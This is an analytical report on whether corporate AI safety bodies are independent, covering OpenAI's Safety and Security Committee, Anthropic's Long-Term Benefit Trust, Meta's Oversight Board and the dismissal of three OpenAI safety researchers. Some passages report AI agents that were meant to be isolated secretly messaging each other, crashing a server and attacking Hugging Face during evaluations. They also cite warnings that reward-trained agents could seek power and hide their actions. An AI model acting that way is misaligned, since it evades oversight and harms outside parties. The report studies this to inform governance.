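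Christiano gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He wrote that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements, and the field might advance more in six months than it had in nearly a decade. Developers also train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, evade human control and hide what they have done. Faster progress would leave less time to solve this problem and make a failure more dangerous.

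Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs. He thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could do much to reduce it if it "rises to the occasion". He did not mean his appointment as an endorsement or a criticism of the company, and he asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

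Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that a second SSC member will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer, which lets him follow its discussions without being a director.

According to Ammon News, OpenAI announced that Christiano would continue advising the government but recuse himself from "OpenAI matters and model evaluations". The recusals must apply to his government work, since he could hardly serve on the SSC without dealing with OpenAI. They prevent him from assessing OpenAI's models for the government while overseeing the company, but they don't remove every conflict, because his general advice on AI policy could still affect OpenAI or its competitors. His personal statement does not mention the recusals, so their exact terms are uncertain.

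Christiano criticised OpenAI on the day he joined, which suggests that he had not been silenced. A sceptic might still see co-optation, since OpenAI gave a place to a well-known advocate of caution while its safety record was under attack. His later conduct will be harder to interpret, because any silence about a risky release may only reflect the confidentiality that Kolter cited in 2025.

Christiano holds one of about five seats, and the agreements already require members to put the mission before profit. People who want faster releases might still object that a safety faction has gained a seat. He would come closer to capturing the committee for that faction if he and his allies also chose its other members or controlled the evidence it receives, but nothing suggests that they do.

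No further change to the SSC's membership or powers has become public since then. OpenAI's list of safety announcements, *Safety*, has nine posts dated between 7 October and 9 November 2026, and none of their titles mentions the committee. The company might well announce a new appointment in its general news instead.

### Does it know enough to disagree with management?

The case for the SSC's independence is stronger than it was in 2024. Altman no longer sits on it, two of its members are not on the company's board, and its chair has said under oath that the committee twice asked for a delay and met no resistance. The SSC can also stop a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit, so managers can't bypass it just by setting lenient thresholds.

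The argument against the SSC's independence concerns its access to information. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Calvin also helped produce Not For Private Gain's review, so the review and his comment are not independent assessments.

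Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders no longer see the nonprofit as a supervisor. That may read too much into his answer, because the question was whether the nonprofit had its own staff for safety research. His answer does suggest that any staff who help the SSC are probably company employees. Even excellent employees could hesitate to contradict the executives who decide their pay.

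The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the SSC could miss. Not For Private Gain's review gives the following dates:

- From 12 May, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages on an improvised board. Some staff noticed in May but did not understand its significance.
- On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
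- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server.
- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days, and the company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Nobody has revealed what the SSC knew at each point. Management could not have told the committee about the attack before noticing it, but some employees had seen the warnings in May and June. If nobody passed those warnings on, the committee could not have intervened before the attack, however willing its members were.

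The incident also happened during training and testing, before any release. After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. The committee's written remit includes model development, but its known interventions all concern launches. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own protections. A committee that meets mainly to discuss launches would have little influence over the first two.

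On the public evidence, the SSC does not meet the test for capture. Control over its membership has moved away from Altman since May 2024, and nothing shows that managers have gained more control over its agenda or the information it receives. But it has always depended on them for information, so although it seems free to disagree with management, it may often lack the knowledge to do so.

The SSC's correspondence from the summer of 2026 would be the most useful evidence. Whether the members learned of the message board or the June alerts within days, or only after the attack became public, would show whether they had a working source of information inside the company. The files on the two delays would also help. A delay that began with the members' own question or a test they had ordered would suggest independent judgement. If management's briefing had already proposed the delay, the committee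 may only have agreed to it.

The SSC acted independently on GPT-6.1 Astra if it objected while managers still planned to launch the model in October. OpenAI could publish the date of any objection, and the date the SSC first saw the test results, without revealing anything about how the model works.

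## Can legal safeguards keep a safety body independent?

Two state agreements protect the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but the nonprofit can still replace the committee's chair. Anthropic tried to solve that problem by having its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), rather than management or investors, choose some of its directors. The trust has no financial stake in the company and elects these directors through a special share. The trustees don't review models, but the directors they choose can overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

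### A share that elects directors

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, these rights push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. The company expected AI to affect many people who have no contract with Anthropic and so can't bargain over the harm AI might do them. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could consider the public interest, but the public couldn't make them do so.

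The trust is a shareholder with a different aim. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the design, which they helped to draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. It worked as follows:

1. In 2023 Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold and which has almost no economic value.
2. The trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors.
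3. That number would rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company raised more money.

The blogger ailabwatch obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in 2024 and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the trust would gain its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November. Comments on a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong quote the rule behind the November date. The third seat was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the directors found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition brought the date forward by two and a half years.

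Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major steps. From July 2024, for example, it had to give five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock carrying half or more of the votes, which left the trust very little time to assess a takeover.

### Who chooses the trustees?

Anthropic's directors chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, though they must consult the directors and the chief executive first. Trustees serve one-year terms, but an outspoken trustee needs only the other trustees' support to stay, unlike an outspoken member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

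The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which pays them only for their time and service. They can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Their right to ask is broader than Zico Kolter's guaranteed access at OpenAI, but they still have to know what to ask for.

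### Late appointments and empty seats

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic names the first trustees: Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves the trust |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves the trust |
| May 2024 | Anthropic announces the trust's first director, Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent |
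| May 2025 | The trust appoints Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, as a director |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, becomes a trustee |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge, becomes a trustee |
| April 2026 | The trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug maker Novartis, as a director |
| 2026, after Cuéllar | Ben Bernanke, former head of the US central bank, becomes a trustee |

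The trust was slow to use its powers. It had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, according to ailabwatch, but Anthropic did not announce Kreps until eight months later. The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but its second director, Hastings, did not join until May 2025. Only three of its five trustee seats were filled from April 2024 until Fontaine joined.

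Anthropic's charter could give the trustees the power to fill board seats but couldn't make them use it. While the seats stayed empty, the directors chosen by founders and investors had more control than they would have had under the planned timetable. This was so even if the trustees were taking time to find good people, and whether Anthropic welcomed the delay or was frustrated by it.

By the time Bernanke joined, Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving, and one place was vacant. The membership had moved away from technical AI safety, which was Christiano's field. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A safety researcher would be useful because the trustees advise on AI risks, though Anthropic could reply that their main job is to pick directors, which calls for sound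 judgement of people more than for skill in testing models. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, where he can vote on releases, which he could not do at Anthropic.

### When can shareholders overrule the trustees?

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and did not want to be stuck with a bad design. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change it:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree.
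- The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A sufficiently large majority of shareholders agrees, with or without the trustees.

Critics found the last of these alarming. An online essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that nobody could judge the trust's strength without knowing how large the majority had to be. Anthropic had not publicly demonstrated that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked.

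The charter that ailabwatch then obtained partly resolved this. Shareholders had two ways to reach the required majority, which excluded Class T stock and non-voting shares, and both became harder in November 2025.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by group | More than half of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A shares (from an early funding round) and of the other voting preferred shares (held mainly by later investors) | At least 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
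| One vote by everyone | At least 75% | At least 85% |

At least 75 per cent of the directors had to agree as well.

Suppose the invented company Tarnfield adopts the stricter version of these rules. The founders hold 30 million of the 100 million shareholder votes, the Series A investors 10 million, the later investors 45 million and the employees 15 million. The trust has elected three of the five directors. Those three delay a profitable model, and the investors try to abolish the trust.

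If every investor and employee supports the plan but the founders all oppose it, it gets 70 million votes, 15 million fewer than it needs when everyone votes together. It also fails if the groups vote separately, because at least 22.5 million of the founders' votes must be in favour. The founders can therefore save the trust with 30 per cent of the votes.

If founders with 24 million votes change sides, the employees' views no longer matter. The separate votes succeed because both groups of investors are already in favour. As few as 61.25 million votes could have been enough (22.5 + 5 + 33.75).

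The plan still needed the directors' approval. Three-quarters of five is 3.75, so four directors had to agree, including at least two of the three whom the trust had elected. The trustees could replace any of those three who seemed likely to give in. On this reading of the charter, shareholders did not need the trustees' consent to abolish the trust, but trustees who knew their rights and acted quickly could have made it hard to do.

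Changing the trust would have been much easier in early 2024, when it was entitled to only one director. The other four directors could have given the board's approval by themselves, and the separate votes could have passed with just over 42.5 million votes, less than half the total. Anthropic intended the trust to become harder to change as its technology grew more powerful.

The charter works alongside a trust agreement that was not public in 2024, so any thresholds in the agreement were unknown. According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement lets the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders, enforce the trust in court. Ailabwatch feared that they could use this right to control the trustees. A later comment on LessWrong reported advice that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules, though the writer had not verified this. The explanation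 is plausible, because a trust set up to serve a purpose has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected that purpose. Still, this leaves enforcement to the company and its investors, whereas state attorneys general can sue OpenAI on the public's behalf.

### What the share offering changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The filing created five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out the role of each:

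- Class A, for the public, has one vote per share.
- Class N, mainly for business partners, generally has no vote.
- Class E, for employees other than the founders, votes only on limited matters.
- Class F has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters.
- Class T elects and removes the trust's directors.

Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders, holds the single Class F share. Each member has one vote on how to use it, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If Anthropic issues more Class A shares, the Class F share automatically gains votes to stay at 50.1 per cent. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that the arrangement starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes the share back without payment 450 days later, and the trust keeps its own rights if its Class T share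 still exists.

These rules protect the trust from outside investors. Even if every public shareholder wanted faster releases, they could not elect a director against the founders' wishes or replace the trust's directors. But the founders now have more ways to limit the trust.

Anthropic's trust may not fully control a majority of the company's board. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and that the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics rewrites other outlets' reporting, so it is a weak source for such an important detail. But thezvi, who read the filing itself, also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier"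 than the others.

If the report is right, the trust can fill three of seven seats (43 per cent) without anyone's permission, down from three of five (60 per cent) under the earlier plan. It is unclear whether the trustees agreed to the change.

The trust's formal control of Anthropic has allowed a member of management to sit on the nominating committee, which must approve the trust's fourth choice. Under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is one of the seven founders and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

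The founders may also be able to change the trust. According to thezvi, they can overrule it if they act together with the employees. Libnanews notes that Class T has its own conditions for amendment, but press accounts of the prospectus do not give the percentages, and the older thresholds of 75 and 85 per cent may no longer apply. Needing the employees' support is a real constraint, since many of them joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. But they also work for the founders, and a delayed model could lower the value of their shares.

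Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They left OpenAI together and have stayed united for years. A trust that could overrule them on everything might also make the mistakes for which critics blamed OpenAI's old board. After that board dismissed Sam Altman, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

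If Israel is right that nothing like the OpenAI dismissal can happen at Anthropic, the trust's directors may be unable to remove a chief executive who has misled them. They could formally do so if all four agreed, but Dario Amodei's staff could threaten to leave, as Altman's did, and no class of shares prevents that. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by Head Topics, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only to a limited extent.

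Anthropic has also set up a safety and risk committee of its board, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Like the trust's members, neither is an AI researcher.

### The trust and the Responsible Scaling Policy

The hardest known test of the trust came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks as its models become more capable. The first version dates from September 2023, the same month Anthropic introduced the trustees. It described a system of safety levels that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outgrew the available safeguards (quoted by the blogger itbb in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). The 2026 version removed the commitment to pause independently of other companies.

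Under the previous version, the directors had to approve any change and consult the trust first. The trustees therefore had a right to give their opinion but no veto, and Anthropic would have bypassed the trust only if it had skipped the consultation. The trustees also had some indirect influence, since two of the directors, Kreps and Hastings, owed their seats to the trust. It is unclear what the trustees advised or how any director voted.

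The trustees may have agreed with the change. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. A trustee with no shares could find this convincing, because a pause by one cautious company might let less cautious competitors overtake it. Financial independence removes one reason to favour fast releases, but it doesn't ensure that trustees will disagree with management.

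Critics see the rewrite as a broken promise. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories included two Nobel laureates, and both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to advance more slowly. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who helped review OpenAI's compliance, had made a similar complaint that autumn.

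Dario Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list included delaying a powerful model called Mythos, strictly filtering biological information, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. A company that cared only about sales would have avoided most of these decisions. But in thezvi's account, Amodei did not credit the trust with any of them, so they are better evidence of the founders' caution than of the trust's power, which will matter most if the founders become less cautious.

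### Protecting a budget instead

Meta's Oversight Board rules on disputed posts, not AI models, but its designers faced a similar problem because the company under review had to pay the reviewers. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, promised $130 million to an irrevocable trust, from which it could not take the money back. It expected the money to last about six years, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million.

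Meta therefore could not punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting that year's budget. This protection weakens as the money runs out, because the board then needs Meta to contribute again. In the last years of the second payment, a board hoping for a third might become more careful about offending Meta.

Anthropic's trust can choose people who run the company, which the Oversight Board can't do. But Anthropic has announced no fund comparable to the Oversight Board's that would let the trustees hire their own testers for years without the company's help.

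The Oversight Board's rulings are also easier to enforce than a safety body's would be. Meta must follow a ruling on an individual post unless doing so could break the law, and anyone can see whether Meta has restored the post. If a safety body ordered a developer to fix a dangerous ability in a model, only people with access to the model and the tests could tell whether the developer had done so.

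### Matching the safeguard to the method of control

Schuett and colleagues don't recommend one design of ethics board for every company. Their options are most useful when matched to the ways a faction can take control. The table lists the appointment and removal of members separately because a company can safeguard one but not the other.

| Design choice | Method of control it can block | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
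|---|---|---|---|
| Separate legal form | Management closes the body or changes whom it reports to | A Delaware trust with rights in the company's charter | Its own trust and company |
| Independent appointment | Management fills seats with allies | Trustees choose their successors after consulting Anthropic | The board's trustees formally appoint members |
| Limits on removal | Management drops people who object | Only one-year terms, but the other trustees decide who stays | Trustees can't remove members for their rulings |
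| Binding decisions | Management ignores the advice | Binding on most of the trust's choices of directors, otherwise advice | Binding on individual posts, otherwise advice |
| Guaranteed resources | Management cuts the budget or withholds information | A right to request both, with exceptions | Money paid in advance, but Meta holds most of the data |

A company can make any one safeguard ineffective by leaving out another. For example, a safety body can't use its veto on a model it never hears about. Making the body a separate legal entity can worsen this problem, because people outside the company are less likely than employees to hear informally about a failed test.

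Schuett and colleagues also discuss the body's responsibilities, which affect who controls its agenda. Managers would find it much harder to keep a model off the agenda if review depended on a measure they can't easily adjust, such as the computing power used in training, and the body could also choose to review any other model.

Strong safeguards can also protect bad trustees. Trustees who choose their own successors might become complacent, or might share an extreme view of AI risk and keep choosing people who agree with them. That is the best argument for letting a large majority of shareholders overrule the trust. But shareholders are most likely to want to overrule it when it costs them money, which may be because it is doing what it was set up to do. A developer could reduce this danger by requiring a second vote a year later, so that an override could not take effect during a dispute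 about a single release.

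## What can outsiders see from public evidence?

A safeguard in a charter or a state agreement protects the public only if somebody notices when a company stops following it. Journalists, researchers and customers can't demand a company's files, so they depend on what becomes public. Companies publish some of this, such as charters and lists of board members, and the rest comes from people who resign, leak, sign letters or sue.

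### What companies publish

Companies often list the members of a council or trust on their websites. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of many web pages, so anyone can compare an old list with a new one. If the copy from 3 March has six names and the one from 20 May has five, somebody probably left in between. But a company may update a page months late, and the method doesn't work for a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), because OpenAI's framework doesn't list its members.

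Charters are more reliable because they are legally binding. A blogger obtained Anthropic's charter from Delaware and learned how large a majority could overrule the company's trust, a figure Anthropic had not publicised. A charter shows who could overrule whom, but not whether anyone has tried. The documents that govern daily work are often private, including the contract that gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right.

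Developers also publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, with many new models. Some cards name the group that reviewed the results. This is some evidence that the review took place, because a developer that invented one would risk being contradicted by its own staff. But outsiders still can't tell how the members voted, which tests they asked for or who wrote the summary they read. The absence of a statement is even harder to interpret. The SSC has made no public statement on GPT-6 Astra, for example, but that may only mean that OpenAI has changed what it publishes.

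### What people reveal

Departures are easy to find because people announce their new jobs, but their reasons for leaving are often unclear or have nothing to do with a safety body. In 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. His resignation attracted a lot of attention, but his warning was about the technology and isn't evidence that anyone had captured Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or its board's safety committee.

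Leaks can reveal what no official document would, such as the recording in which a Microsoft vice-president explained why he was shrinking the ethics team. But the leaker chooses what to pass on, and readers seldom learn why. A leaked account can also be factually accurate but contain a misleading word, as may have happened when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "disbanded" its Preparedness team.

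People who sign open letters accept some risk, so their signatures count as evidence. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a reprint of an NPR report. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. The number of signatures shows that the worry was widespread, but it is little evidence of whether the SAG still controlled its own agenda. Employees who agree with a letter may also not sign it because they fear for their jobs.

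Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents and executives to testify, as *Musk v. Altman* did. But the process takes years, and a complaint gives only one side's case. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under its public nuisance and unfair business practices laws. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

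The state has not yet proved any of this. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but does not know firsthand. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

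Bonta also complained that OpenAI's lack of transparency left the full extent of the violations unknown. He has an interest in saying so, but his office already had a right to quarterly meetings with senior OpenAI staff. If he still lacked basic facts, people without that right can expect to learn much less. The suit might eventually help them. It names both the company and OpenAI's nonprofit, which includes the SSC, so the state could ask for the committee's correspondence from the summer of 2026, although a settlement might keep it private.

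### How long changes stay hidden

The delays in this table are arithmetic from the known dates, several of which are approximate.

| What happened | When | When the public learned | Channel | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2014 ethics board stopped meeting | After one meeting in 2015 | March 2021 | A reporter's book | More than 5 years |
| Sam Altman allegedly misreported the lawyers' view on reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 2026 | Court testimony | More than 2 years |
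| The SSC asked OpenAI to delay two models | Between September 2024 and May 2026 | May 2026 | Court testimony | Up to 20 months |
| Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had finished its review | Late 2022 | 2024 | A former researcher, then Microsoft's admission | At least a year |
| Anthropic set the majorities that could overrule its trust | 2023 | 2024 | A blogger who obtained the charter | About a year |
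| Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team | October 2022 | March 2023 | Former members and a leaked recording | 5 months |
| DeepMind's talks on independence ended | April 2021 | May 2021 | A leak to a newspaper | 1 month |
| OpenAI divided up the leadership of Preparedness | End of July 2026 | August 2026 | A leak, partly disputed by OpenAI | Weeks |
| Axon announced school drones without its ethics board's advice | Early June 2022 | 6 June 2022 | Members' resignation statement | Days |
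| OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers | About 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | A leak to a newspaper | Days at most |
| Google closed its advisory council | 4 April 2019 | 4 April 2019 | Google's statement | None |

Closures and dismissals became public fastest, because the people removed knew what had happened and no longer had a seat or a job to protect. Reorganisations took weeks or months to become public, because most of the staff stayed and the company could describe the change as routine.

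Skipped reviews, private assurances and a board that stopped meeting took the longest to become public. When a board does not meet, there is no event to report, and only the people present may know about a false assurance. The public learned of these cases from a book, a trial and a former researcher, not from company announcements. Evidence in a company's favour can also stay secret. For months or longer, outsiders could not give the SSC credit for requesting two delays because they did not know about the requests.

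The real delays are probably longer than the table suggests, because it can include only changes that somebody has discovered. If managers took control of a committee's evidence in 2024 and this becomes public in 2030, the table would not include it yet. None of the rows is a proven case of capture, either because capture is rare or because nobody may have found it yet.

### Why departures are weak evidence

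The value of a signal depends on how much more often it appears in captured bodies than in healthy ones. Suppose there are 100 safety bodies, of which 20 are captured. The numbers in this example and the next table are invented. A senior member resigns within a year at 80 per cent of the captured bodies, but also at 50 per cent of the healthy ones, because rivals offer more money or people want to start their own companies. Documents showing that management overruled an objection become public at 30 per cent of captured bodies and 5 per cent of healthy ones.

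| Signal | Captured bodies with it | Healthy bodies with it | Chance that a body with the signal is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior member resigns | 16 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 16 ÷ 56 = 29% |
| A documented objection that management overruled | 6 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |

Before seeing any evidence, an outsider should put the chance that a board has been captured at 20 per cent. A resignation raises it only to about 29 per cent, because resignations occur at most captured boards but also at many healthy ones. A documented objection raises it to 60 per cent.

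The stronger signal, a documented objection, is much less useful when it is absent. Of the 100 bodies, 90 have no documented objection, and 14 of those are captured. Finding no objection therefore lowers the estimated chance that a body is captured only from 20 to about 16 per cent, which is little reason for confidence.

Several resignations are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. Three independent resignations would raise the estimate to about 51 per cent. If the three people left together to found a company, their resignations should count as one signal, and the estimate would stay at 29 per cent. The departures from OpenAI that Daniel Kokotajlo counted are therefore more informative if he was right that nobody coordinated them.

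The 30 per cent figure is questionable because a fully captured body might have stopped objecting. The figure is based on the assumptions that many objections come during a struggle for control and that the record survives. If captured bodies produced documented objections no more often than healthy ones, outsiders could learn nothing about capture from an objection. They would still learn that management had overruled somebody, which may matter more to a person deciding whether to trust the model.

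### What the AI Safety Index measures

Ratings combine many signals into a grade. The best-known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

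For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four companies failed. Only one of the four indicators in this area concerns a company's structure and mandate, and the other three concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. A separate area, on safety frameworks, includes an indicator for risk governance. Reviewers could consider who appoints a safety committee under either the structure indicator or the risk governance one, but no indicator is devoted to it.

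The reviewers rely mainly on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, according to *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026). The institute also sends out a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies completed. Five of eight had completed it for the December 2025 edition (Fortune, 2025), and the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called their participation a win for transparency.

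Outsiders can check some of the answers that companies give about their safety practices. In responses that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the groups that had tested its models, and any of them could have contradicted it. Answers about how an internal committee works are harder to check, because usually no one outside the company has seen the committee at work.

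The July 2026 edition detected changes in written rules well and made useful findings about formal power. It criticised Anthropic for removing the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It advised OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the SAG, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. But its key findings and recommendations mention neither the review that Microsoft bypassed in India nor the teams that OpenAI dispersed.

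The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades could not reflect the later attack on Hugging Face, the dispute about the Preparedness team or the October dismissals. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C after the December edition, but each reviewer weighs 37 indicators privately, so nobody can trace the fall to a particular safety body.

Capture could easily leave a grade unchanged. If product managers took over the Release Group at the invented company Tarnfield but left its published rules and whistleblowing policy alone, reviewers working from public documents would have no reason to lower the grade. The index is also not fully independent of other critics. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin worked on Not For Private Gain's review.

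### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in October 2026. They left an unusually large amount of public evidence, but the reason for their dismissal is still disputed. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the attack with another nonprofit, Redwood Research.

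The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

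Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, of being the leaker. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak's job required talking to him. Some of the three had also exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October, the day the story was first reported.

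The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had communicated with a third party through unsanctioned channels, and Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

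OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In its public statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company cited "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe the breach. It said it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

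Balesni, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. All three denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denied leaking any to The Information. METR has since hired him, so it presumably believed him.

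Both accounts may be partly true. A company investigating a leak has good reason to object to self-deleting messages, even if the senders only wanted privacy. The deleted messages can no longer show whether the researchers were guilty. But OpenAI could have explained the breach in general terms without revealing how Astra works. Its silence doesn't prove a pretext, but it also gives outsiders no reason to reject the researchers' account.

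An earlier case makes the researchers' account somewhat more plausible. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI made itself look worse by telling Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong. He thinks the experience may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 case.

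No reply from the SSC, the SAG or the Mission Advisory Council to the researchers' letter has become public. OpenAI's research leaders answered instead, and a memo to staff said the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. The statement therefore shouldn't change an outsider's estimate of whether OpenAI agreed. No court, regulator or independent investigator has published findings on the dismissals.

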